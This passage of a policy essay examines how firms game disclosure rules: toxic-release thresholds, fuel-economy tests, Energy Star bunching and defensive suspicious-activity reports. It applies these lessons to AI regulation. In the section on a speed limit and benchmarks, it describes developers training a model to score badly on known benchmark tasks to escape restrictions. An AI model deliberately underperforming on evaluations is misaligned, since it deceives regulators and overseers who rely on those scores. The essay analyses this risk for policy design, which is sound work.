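For *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998), the Hampshire Research Institute telephoned facilities and asked why their figures had changed. The answers differed sharply between two parts of the inventory, releases and total waste. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) cites the survey as finding that changes in plant operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions in releases. Graham and Miller cite it as finding that half of the reductions in total waste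 between 1991 and 1994 were changes on paper.

Total waste includes chemicals that a plant recycles or treats as well as those it releases, which probably explains the difference. Plants had to count recycled chemicals as waste, but not chemicals they recovered "in process". EPA's instructions did not define in-process recovery, which made it easier to relabel recycling. If a plant releases 1,000 pounds of a chemical and recovers 9,000 pounds for reuse, classifying the recovery as part of the production process cuts its reported waste from 10,000 pounds to 1,000. Its reported releases stay at 1,000 pounds because the recovered chemical never left the plant.

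The survey relied on companies' own accounts of their reports, and few would volunteer that an improvement was fictitious. A fall attributed to "operations and production" could also come from lower output rather than cleaner technology, since a plant that makes less usually pollutes less.

Some changes of method made companies look worse. When the pulp and paper industry's trade association adopted new estimating methods for 1994, reported methanol emissions rose tenfold at some mills. Graham and Miller also note that some companies may have started with cautious, high estimates and then switched to measurements, causing sudden, unintended drops in reported emissions. A regulator therefore can't assume that every change of method is strategic, but it does have to remove the effect of each change before interpreting the trend.

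### Dropping below the threshold

A plant near a reporting threshold can report a large reduction in releases after making only a small one. For example, if a plant releases a tenth of the cleaning solvent it uses and cuts its use from 12,000 pounds to 9,900, its releases fall from 1,200 pounds to 990. Because its use is now below the 10,000-pound threshold, it no longer has to report the solvent, and the inventory shows a drop of the full 1,200 pounds.

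| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent used | 12,000 lb | 9,900 lb | −17.5% |
| Solvent released | 1,200 lb | 990 lb | −17.5% |
| Releases in the inventory | 1,200 lb | No report | −100% |

If there are ten such plants and two of them make this cut, reported releases fall 20%, from 12,000 pounds to 9,600, while actual releases fall 3.5%, to 11,580 pounds. Of the 2,400 pounds no longer reported, 1,980 still go into the air.

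Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of Massachusetts's observed decline in reported releases may have come from plants that stopped reporting because of the thresholds. Analysts who sorted facilities into four groups by performance, and ignored behaviour around the thresholds, could put a facility in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. Both figures are upper limits, and they don't show how many plants fell below a threshold on purpose, since some will have done so because business was slow.

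A plant can also fall below the reporting threshold without reducing its total use of toxic chemicals. If it replaces half of its 12,000 pounds of solvent with a different listed solvent, it uses 6,000 pounds of each and reports neither. If it switches entirely to an unlisted chemical, it stops reporting, however harmful the new chemical is. Plants can tell EPA why they no longer report, with options such as closure, pollution prevention or an exemption, but they don't have to.

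A second threshold applies to plants that stay in the inventory. A plant with no more than 500 pounds of a chemical in its total waste can usually file a short form that names the chemical but gives no quantities. In December 2006 EPA allowed more facilities to use the short form. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, warned in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* that the public could lose information.

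Lower thresholds make it harder for plants to avoid reporting. In January 2001, EPA cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, according to the Mercatus Center. But a lower threshold also brings in plants that did not have to report before, which raises the total even if no plant pollutes more. The general threshold for making or processing a chemical fell from 75,000 pounds in 1987 to 25,000 in 1989, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Thresholds for reporting* (2010), so comparisons with the earliest totals may understate the real decline. To measure a trend, an analyst has to follow the same plants under the same rules.

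### Checking the reports against other data

EPA runs its own air monitors, so researchers could check the figures without asking the companies. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported air emissions with the concentrations at the monitors. When plants reported large drops, the measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount. The comparison is imperfect because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions elsewhere.

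They also examined the first digits of the figures. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. Under Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who invent or adjust figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow it and the plants' reports do not, the reports deserve suspicion. Lead and nitric acid stood out in the study, and Currie and Schmieder describe both as underreported relative to the monitors.

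An odd pattern of digits is a reason to inspect a plant, but it can't prove that anyone cheated. For example, EPA lets plants report most releases under 1,000 pounds as a range, and some public data tools replace the range with its midpoint of 5, 250 or 750 pounds. This substitution alone would create too many fives and sevens. Accuracy can also change over time. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used the same law in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that the lead figures had become more reliable.

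Currie and Schmieder matched reported releases with births and infant deaths in large US counties, and found that babies did worse in years when reported releases were higher. The link was stronger for chemicals known to harm development than for other toxic chemicals, and stronger for leaks near the ground than for smokestack emissions, which travel further and are more likely to have been treated. This pattern would be unlikely if companies had largely made up their figures.

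Reported toluene releases in these counties fell from an average of 340 pounds per square mile to about 75. The researchers estimate that this decline led to about 220 fewer infant deaths in 2000. That figure is the estimated benefit of lower releases, regardless of why they fell.

### How much disclosure achieved

The first reports surprised even people who followed pollution closely. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoia. When companies later filed their own reports, the total was 2.7 billion pounds.

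James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day EPA first published the figures. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

Graham and Miller describe executives whose overriding goal was to get off the published lists of top polluters before the next edition. That goal favoured quick improvements in cleaning and maintenance over slow redesigns of products. The lists ranked companies by total pounds, so a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a carcinogen. Even so, reported releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, compared with 7% for all listed chemicals.

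It is still uncertain how much of the overall decline resulted from disclosure. *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of circuit board makers, points out that nobody tracked these releases before the inventory began, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. The Clean Air Act of 1990 also tightened controls on toxic air emissions during the same years. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the national reduction in releases to water. One had closed, one was running below capacity, and one had installed controls under a legal agreement with EPA.

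Research on the public's response is also mixed. Early studies found little sign that households acted on the figures, but later additions to the inventory did lower home prices within a few miles of the most toxic plants. The raw data may have been too hard to use. *Information Disclosure Policy* (Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, 2008) calls the inventory massive and complex, and examines state governments' attempts to process it for the public. Disclosure probably contributed to real cuts, but researchers cannot cleanly separate its effect from those of regulation and changes in production. The decline has not been steady either. *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* (Borst, 2025) reports that releases rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023.

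Pollution can also shift between air, water and land, or from one plant to another. Between 1995 and 1999, reported air emissions fell by more than 20%, while discharges to surface water rose by 32% and off-site disposal on land by 46%. Part of the shift to land happened because a large metal recycler had raised its prices. Matthew Gibson's *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (2019) found a more worrying pattern in the inventory. Plants under stricter air rules released more into water relative to air, and their owners' plants in other counties emitted more into the air. Gibson could detect this only because plants report releases to air, water and land together.

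### Thresholds and counting methods in AI reporting

SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue have the same weakness as EPA's 10,000-pound threshold. A developer that trains its largest model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law, much as a plant that uses 9,900 pounds of solvent falls outside the inventory. The plant at least has to use less solvent to stay under the threshold, whereas a developer with better training methods could stay under it and still build a more capable model than last year's.

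A threshold based on model size would also be a poor guide to automated research because size is only loosely related to how much research AI does. EPA's thresholds have a similar problem, since they depend on how much of a chemical a plant uses when the concern is how much it releases. Thousands of copies of a modest model could run more experiments than a few copies of a huge one. A revenue threshold could miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Because only a handful of companies would report, losing one could change the national totals far more than losing one plant among 21,000.

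Companies could also easily change how they measure automation. Suppose AI leads 40 of a company's 100 research tasks, each taking an hour, and people lead the other 60, each taking two hours. If the company switched from counting tasks to counting hours, its reported share of AI-led work would fall from 40% to 25% even though the work itself had not changed. A regulator could tell that the drop came from the new method if the company had to report that year's figure both ways.

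Outside data would be harder to find for automated AI research than for toxic emissions. Purchases of chips and electricity give a rough check on a company's claims about computing power, as EPA's monitors did for air emissions. But no outside data show whether a person or an AI chose the next experiment, so a government would need an audit to check what a company reports about that.

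## Fuel and energy labels: fitting products to the test

Unlike a factory, which can drop out of the Toxics Release Inventory, a carmaker can't avoid the official fuel rating, because it can't sell a car without one. To get a better rating, it has to change the car, or at least the one it sends to the laboratory. Some changes save fuel on the road, and others only improve the rating. Companies have the most reason to make the second kind when the rating moves in steps, or when they know in advance exactly what the test involves.

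The US gas guzzler tax rises in steps, so a carmaker owes $1,000 on each car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on a car rated at 22.5 or higher. The label in the car's window has smaller steps, because it rounds the rating to the nearest whole number and shows 24.5 as 25. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers adjusted their ratings to land just on the favourable side of both kinds of cut-off. The carmakers saved tax or got a better number on the label. The government lost revenue on cars that burned almost as much fuel as before, and buyers saw the same number on cars that differed by nearly a full mile per gallon.

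### Heavier cars in Japan

Some standards change in steps according to a feature other than the one the government wants to improve. Japan set fuel economy targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars, and judged each company on the average across all the cars it sold. Under the older of two sets of rules, adding 10 kg to a 1,510 kg car cut its target by almost a fifth, from 13 km per litre to 10.5.

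Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used official data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They sorted the models into 10 kg bands and fitted a smooth curve to the number of models in the bands away from the cut-offs. They used the curve to estimate how many models would have been at each cut-off if the rule had not rewarded extra weight. The table compares that estimate with the actual number at four cut-offs, using cars from 2001 to 2008.

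| Cut-off | Target below and above it (km per litre) | Models at the cut-off, relative to the number expected | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,270 kg | 16 → 13 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13 → 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 → 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 → 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

When the government moved the cut-offs in 2009, the clusters of car weights moved with them, which suggests that the cut-offs caused the clustering, not some unrelated engineering reason. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers had made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. That is probably too low, because their method assumes that no carmaker added enough weight to jump two classes.

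The extra weight made the cars burn more fuel, which defeated the purpose of the rule, and made them more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. A rough calculation in the paper puts the harm at about 100 additional deaths, or $1 billion, over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

Japan used weight classes because a single target for all cars would require expensive changes to large ones and hardly any to small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight classes did better than a single target on its own but worse than a single target with trading, in which companies that beat the target sell credits to those that miss it. In the journal version of the study, the estimated cost of the weight-based rule was twice that of a single target with trading, according to High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*.

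A subsidy that Japan introduced in 2009 also suggests that the steps led carmakers to make cars heavier. Buyers received about $1,000 if their model met the new target for its weight. Most ordinary cars that came to qualify between 2008 and 2012 had become more efficient but also heavier. Japan's very small "kei" cars fell in a range where the target hardly changed with weight, and most of those that came to qualify had become more efficient and slightly lighter. The comparison is imperfect because people who buy kei cars may care more about fuel economy.

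### Refrigerators at the Energy Star line

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for products that beat the legal minimum for energy efficiency by a set percentage. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, examined the refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 and found that models clustered at the legal minimum and at the Energy Star requirement. Few models went much beyond the Energy Star requirement unless the government had announced a stricter one.

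Refrigerators with the label sold for 1% to 6% more than similar ones without it. That is about what shoppers were willing to pay for the label, so manufacturers and retailers kept much of its value. Some shoppers paid far more for it than they could expect to save on electricity. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) found that the simple label drew some people's attention to energy use but may have led others to ignore the mandatory label beside it, which gives the running cost.

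Clustering at this line still did some good, because a refrigerator has to use less electricity to reach it. The government raised the requirement from 10% better than the legal minimum to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008, with about a year's notice each time. Manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement within that year and withdrew models that had lost the label. In simulations in Houde (2013), an early draft of *Bunching with the Stars*, the programme performed "surprisingly well" on economic efficiency even though companies behaved strategically. Houde also raises the possibility that manufacturers hold back better designs so that the government won't set a stricter requirement.

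Defenders of labels often point to trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. The United States required food companies to list them from 2006, and many companies removed them from their recipes. That label also has a step, because a company can declare zero if a food has less than half a gram per serving, so it could keep a little trans fat and still advertise none. Cities were banning trans fats in restaurants during the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the label.

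### Europe's laboratory test

Europe's official fuel rating came from a test in which a driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. Carmakers paid the testing facilities, and loose rules let them tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors, overinflate the tyres and remove optional equipment to save weight. They could also tune an engine to run especially well at the test speeds.

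The rating had been in use for about a decade before much money depended on it. In 2007 the European Union announced limits on each carmaker's average carbon dioxide emissions, as calculated from the same test. Carmakers would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per car if they had left their cars unchanged. Several national governments also began to tax cars according to the rating.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, checked the ratings against records from a Dutch fuel card company. Drivers typed in their mileage whenever they bought fuel, which gave the researchers actual fuel use for 266,000 drivers over 24 million visits to the pump. They defined the gap as

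gap = (fuel use on the road − official fuel use) ÷ official fuel use

The gap between official and on-road fuel use was about 12% for the oldest cars and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official fuel use fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models. On-road fuel use fell only from 6.5 litres to 5.9 between the 2008 and 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

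Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven wastefully. That could explain why the gap was large, but not why it grew, unless people drove each new generation of cars more wastefully than the last. The gap still grew after the researchers adjusted for car model, distance driven and month. It also grew for all ten brands with the most data.

Car buyers seem to have gained overall. They paid more for fuel than the rating led them to expect, but tuning a car to the test costs less than making it efficient, and competition pushed carmakers to pass on some of the savings in lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the car market, the lower prices were worth much more to buyers than the bad information cost them. They reached the same conclusion in the published version (2021). Everyone affected by climate change lost, because the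 emission cuts that were reported but never happened would have been worth about $1.2 billion a year. The price effect is modeled, not observed, but it would help explain why customers were not the ones who forced a change.

Volkswagen went further than tuning. In 2015 American regulators revealed that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. This was fraud, and Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. A carmaker that taped over the seams, however, broke no rule, and its car did perform in the laboratory as reported, so regulators had to change the test to stop the taping.

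### What regulators changed

A continuous scale is one remedy for steps. Since 2012 the American standard has followed a smooth curve that sets easier targets for cars with a larger footprint, the rectangle between the four tyres. If Japan had replaced the 2.5 km-per-litre drop at 1,520 kg with an even slope across the 250 kg class below it, adding 10 kg would have lowered the target by 0.1 km per litre. A continuous scale removes the large reward for a small change, but it gives every carmaker a slight reason to build larger cars. It also produces no clusters that would reveal this behaviour, which is one reason Ito and Sallee studied Japan and not the United States.

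To counter tuning, Europe began replacing its old test in 2017 with a stricter and more realistic one. Since 2021, new cars have also carried a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses data from the meters of about 8 million cars, along with mileage and fuel records that German drivers entered on a website. The table shows how far emissions on the road exceeded the official figure.

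| Year of registration | Test | Drivers' records | On-board meters | On-board meters, plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | — | — |
| 2016 | Old | 37% | — | — |
| 2021 | New | About 11% | 18% | 265% |
| 2023 | New | About 12% | 19% | 401% |

The new test therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the gap for ordinary cars, judging by the drivers' records, but the gap has since begun to grow again. The meters give higher figures partly because their data include company cars, which are scarce on the website. The meter data covered only 13% of the cars registered in 2023, so that year's figures are the least certain.

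Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars, excluding fully electric ones, fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that these cars' actual emissions on the road fell by only 1%. Most of the real reduction across the whole fleet came from people switching to electric cars.

The official figures for plug-in hybrids were wrong for another reason. These cars can run on a battery or on fuel, so the official figure depends on an assumption about how often owners charge them. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per km on fuel and nothing on its battery. If the rules set the battery's share of its distance at 85%, its official figure is 22.5 grams. If its owner drives only 25% of the distance on the battery, it emits 112.5 grams, five times as much. This gap requires no tampering, and a carmaker can improve the official figure by fitting a larger battery, even if the owner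 rarely charges it.

The European Union began correcting that assumption in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. However, electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Another proposal would tighten a carmaker's target whenever its gap grew, so tuning a car to the test would no longer help it comply.

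### A speed limit and a known benchmark for AI

A rule that imposed new duties once AI progress reached twice its earlier speed, a threshold like the one Anthropic has adopted, would have a single large step. A developer at 1.9 times the earlier speed could stay below the line by postponing a release or a few big experiments until the next reporting period. Allowances could have the same effect as Japan's weight classes. If the rule allowed companies with more human reviewers to move faster, companies would hire up to the required number, whether or not the reviewers had time to review the work.

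A regulator would find this hard to detect. Ito and Sallee could see clusters because Japan had more than a thousand car models on sale each year and recorded the weight of each. Five AI companies reporting monthly would produce only sixty figures a year, each an estimate with a wide margin of error. If duties increased gradually with speed, companies would have less incentive to stop just short of a threshold, but, as with the American curve, the regulator would have no obvious place to look for gaming.

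A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, has the same weakness as Europe's old fuel test if developers know the tasks in advance. A company that faced restrictions for a high score could train its model to do badly on those tasks, and one that wanted to impress investors could train it to do well on them. In Europe, the gap between rated and actual fuel use stayed fairly small for years while little depended on the rating, then widened quickly once fines and taxes were tied to it, as Goodhart's law would predict. A benchmark that tracks research ability well today could likewise become less accurate once a law refers to it.

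The plug-in hybrid example is a warning about figures that assume how people behave. A count of code changes approved by engineers is one such figure, since the engineers may not have read them. The closest equivalent to an on-board meter would be the company's own logs, which could be used to check how long engineers had each change open and how often they sent one back.

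## Suspicious activity reports: too many reports to read

American banks and other financial firms file about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day, telling the government about possible crimes by their customers. A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report a money launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer, so it has a reason to report both. This practice, called defensive reporting, adds to the number of reports and can make it harder for investigators to tell which ones matter.

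### What banks have to report

The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later rules, a bank must send FinCEN a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Banks need no judgement to apply this rule, and criminals evade it by splitting their deposits. Since 1996, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime, generally if it involves at least $5,000. They must file within 30 days of detecting the facts that prompt the report, or 60 days if they cannot identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

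The economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) that officials deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not design their payments around a definition. Most of what banks review is innocent. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

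Firms can face very large fines for missing suspicious activity. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three penalty cases, including one against TD Bank, that together cost the firms more than $1.3 billion. Nobody fines a bank for reporting a legal payment, even though one mistaken report named Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. Filing can also protect a bank. BuzzFeed News found that banks could report a suspicious payment and then keep processing it and earning money from it with little risk of prosecution.

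### How many reports anyone uses

In 1995, GAO found that financial institutions were reporting tens of thousands of suspicious transactions a year. According to FinCEN, they filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. The number grew partly because rules extended the reporting duty to casinos, money transmitters and other businesses. A few large firms file many of the reports, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* attributes about 45% of that year's reports to ten filers.

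The best-known figure on the use of suspicious activity reports comes from the banks. Those that kept track told the Bank Policy Institute that law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4% of their reports in 2017. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) gave the same percentage in a letter about 2025 filings, so it may have been repeating the old survey. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate on behalf of the industry, put the share below 10%, and close to zero for some types of report. These figures leave out reports that investigators used without contacting the bank, because the bank wouldn't know about them.

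Computer records measure the use of cash reports more directly. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This is still a rough measure of use, because an investigator can read some of a report's contents in the search results without opening it, or download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. Investigators probably open a larger share of suspicious activity reports, since cash reports mostly describe lawful activity.

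Critics prefer to count the investigations that reports start. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the reports of all kinds that firms filed in 2025 with the number of criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that began with one. The 275 is an estimate based on earlier years' caseloads. It covers only the IRS and was calculated using only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. Counting investigations that began with any kind of report would raise the estimate to about 308, which is still small next to 28.7 million.

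### How higher fines can destroy information

Suppose a bank files 2,000 reports a year, 500 of them about real crimes, and an agency has time to read 2,000. Then fines rise, and the bank starts reporting anything doubtful.

| | Before fines rise | After fines rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Reports about real crimes | 500 | 800 |
| Share about real crimes | 25% | 4% |
| Reports the agency can read | 2,000 | 2,000 |
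| Real crimes it finds, reading at random | 500 | About 80 |

The bank now reports 300 more real crimes than before, but the agency finds 420 fewer. To find 500 again, it would have to read 12,500 reports.

Takáts (2011), the published version of the "crying wolf" paper, shows how a fine can produce this result even when the bank is honest. In the model, a bank decides whether to monitor a single payment, at a cost m. If it does, it gets a signal that the payment is suspicious or ordinary, which is correct with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to file a report, at a cost c. The agency sees only whether the bank filed, because a short report cannot carry everything the bank knows about a customer. It investigates harder where laundering is more likely. If the agency proves laundering in an unreported payment, the bank pays a fine F.

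Now take a payment that looks ordinary. There is still a small probability, β₀, that it is laundering, and a probability I₀ that the agency would discover the truth without a report. The bank will leave the payment unreported only if the expected fine is no more than the cost of filing:

β₀ × I₀ × F ≤ c

Once F rises above c/(β₀I₀), reporting ordinary payments as well is cheaper for the bank. The agency then learns nothing from a report, because the bank files one for every payment.

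For example, suppose 10% of payments are laundering, the sign is right 80% of the time, and monitoring and filing cost $100 each. Suppose also that the agency's best policy is to investigate each payment hard enough to have a chance of discovering the truth equal to twice the probability that the payment is laundering. If the bank reports only suspicious payments, 31% of the reported payments are laundering, compared with 2.7% of the rest. The agency therefore discovers the truth about 62% of reported payments and 5.4% of unreported ones. The results depend on the fine as follows.

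| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Laundering the agency uncovers |
|---|---|---|
| None, or very low | Monitors nothing and reports nothing | 20% |
| About $29,000 to $68,000 | Monitors, and reports suspicious payments | 50% |
| Above about $68,000 | Monitors, and reports every payment | 20% |

With the highest fines, the agency therefore catches no more launderers than it would with no fine, and the bank has spent money on monitoring and paperwork. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the agency will then investigate harder anyway. That raises I₀, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report.

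A charge for each report helps because it raises c, the bank's cost of reporting. If the bank in the example had to pay $100 per report on top of its own costs, a wider range of fines would work, from about $35,000 to $137,000. The bank would be less likely to send a weak report, and a government that set the fine slightly too high would do less damage. Takáts suggests returning the money to the industry as a whole, since the charge is meant to make banks more selective.

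It is unclear how much work filing a report now takes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a Bank Policy Institute survey found that one report takes 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. The estimates differ partly over whether to include the time spent reviewing alerts and investigating customers. In the model, that time counts as monitoring, and a bank that files on everything doubtful could save some of it.

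### Evidence of defensive filing

Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports every year. Money laundering prosecutions rose until 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed. In 2005, FinCEN warned that firms were increasingly convinced that the way to avoid scrutiny was to file more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

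This matches the model's prediction, but it is weak evidence. It consists of a few national totals over a few years, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Estimates of money laundering are very rough.

A better-controlled study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), points the other way. It used confidential Italian data to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, notably when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible, since raising the fine in the model improves reporting until the fine passes an upper limit, and the penalties Italian banks faced may have been below that limit. Inspectors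 can also examine how a bank monitors its customers, whereas the fine in the model depends only on whether the bank missed a case.

### The case for a large store

Officials don't read reports at random, although the example assumed they do. An investigator who already has a suspect searches FinCEN's database for the name. For that purpose the 20,000 reports are better than the 2,000, because they include 300 more real crimes and the search leaves out reports that don't name the suspect.

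FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches by officials in the 2025 fiscal year. IRS criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases, and in 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main subject already appeared in at least one report. The FBI linked 47.6% of active investigations in its organised crime and drug programme to a suspicious activity report or a cash report. GAO found that officials had opened 52% of cash reports naming more than 50 parties in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all cash reports, because reports with more names turn up in more searches.

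A match does not mean that the report helped, because firms file more than 20 million cash reports a year and many business owners will be in the database whether or not they have done anything wrong. In FinCEN's survey of users, 90% of respondents said that the data helped them identify new leads, but the agency concedes that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO has recommended that FinCEN make its surveys more reliable and that the Justice Department develop government-wide data on outcomes.

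Anthony's more basic objection is that if most reports become useful only after investigators suspect someone, investigators could get the same records from the bank with a warrant, and the government would not have to collect millions of reports about innocent people. Warrants would be slower, though, and an investigator may not know which banks to ask. The collected reports seem valuable for learning more about a known suspect, but they are less useful for finding an unknown one, which is the task that defensive reporting makes harder.

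### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

American regulators have begun to reduce the pressure to file. In October 2025 they confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a report (NCUA, 2025). A Treasury official had acknowledged banks' complaint that this paperwork was "increasingly onerous". The paperwork also encouraged defensive filing, because a bank that had to write up its reasons for not filing might find it just as easy to file.

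In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change. It acknowledged in the proposal that a bank cannot detect every illicit payment, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators would generally take significant action only over "significant or systemic failures". The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN's director told Congress that the government did not want firms to spend time and money on reports of little value to law enforcement (Gacki, 2026, *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*).

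The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. The proposal follows Takáts's advice to relax the penalty for a single missed case, but not the advice to charge for reports. Wilful violations also continue to draw large fines, including $125 million against UBS Financial Services in August.

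Treasury may also raise the dollar thresholds, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026). That would reduce cash reports much more than suspicious activity reports. In an analysis cited by GAO, FinCEN found that doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

### Whether AI can do the reading

Members of Congress have discussed using AI to help banks spot crime and to support investigators, and have raised concerns about privacy and oversight, according to Orrick (2026). AI could read 4.8 million reports a year, but its usefulness would depend on how well it sorted them.

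Suppose a program screens all 20,000 reports in the earlier example and flags 90% of those about real crimes and 5% of the others. It passes on 720 real cases and 960 false alarms. The agency has time to read all 1,680, so it finds 720 crimes, more than it found before fines rose. If the program instead flags 25% of the reports that don't involve crimes, it passes on 5,520 in total, and an agency that reads 2,000 of them at random finds about 260 crimes.

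A program can sort reports only by what is in them or in other records. Takáts's model is too pessimistic on this point, because a real report describes what happened, and investigators can compare it with other reports. But a bank that files to protect itself may leave out the detail that separates a strong suspicion from a weak one. GAO also found that few agencies record which reports led to an indictment or conviction, so such a program would be hard to train. The agency would still need people to investigate the 720 cases.

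AI also makes reports cheaper to write. Takáts warned that new technology would lower the cost of filing and so encourage banks to file too many reports. If the cost of filing in the model falls from $100 to $30 and the cost of monitoring stays the same, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor its customers would also make it report all of them.

AI developers could be in a similar position. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to report a critical incident but not for reporting a trivial one. A handful of developers reporting monthly or quarterly would file few reports, but their AI agents could draft long ones on every doubtful event with almost no effort. A state office might then need AI to read them, possibly a model made by one of the developers that filed them.

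### Overload among the public

Ordinary readers have less time than officials and no duty to read anything. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that laws requiring companies to inform consumers usually fail. One reason is that a single document can be too long or complex to absorb. Another is that people receive disclosures from every lender, doctor, shop and website they deal with, and each new one leaves people less attention for the rest. Lawmakers tend to overlook this effect because they judge each disclosure separately.

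Other companies have the same one-sided incentive as banks. Takáts points out that a firm can lose a lawsuit for omitting a warning but not for adding an unnecessary one, so warnings multiply and customers stop reading them. The average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000.

Richard Craswell, another law professor, replied in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success or Failure* (2013) that consumers' understanding is often the wrong test, because a disclosure can also work by pushing companies to improve what they sell. The Toxics Release Inventory fits this argument, since executives seem to have reacted to its early figures more than households did.

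## Air safety and data breach reports: when people stop speaking openly

A bank reports too much because it risks a fine for staying silent, whereas someone who risks punishment for what a report reveals may write nothing down. Organisations then lose candor, the willingness to record and share unfavourable information when no rule requires it. American aviation has protected candor for fifty years by shielding pilots who admit mistakes. After a data breach, an American company can face lawsuits that draw on its own investigators' findings, so its lawyers often tell the investigators not to write a report.

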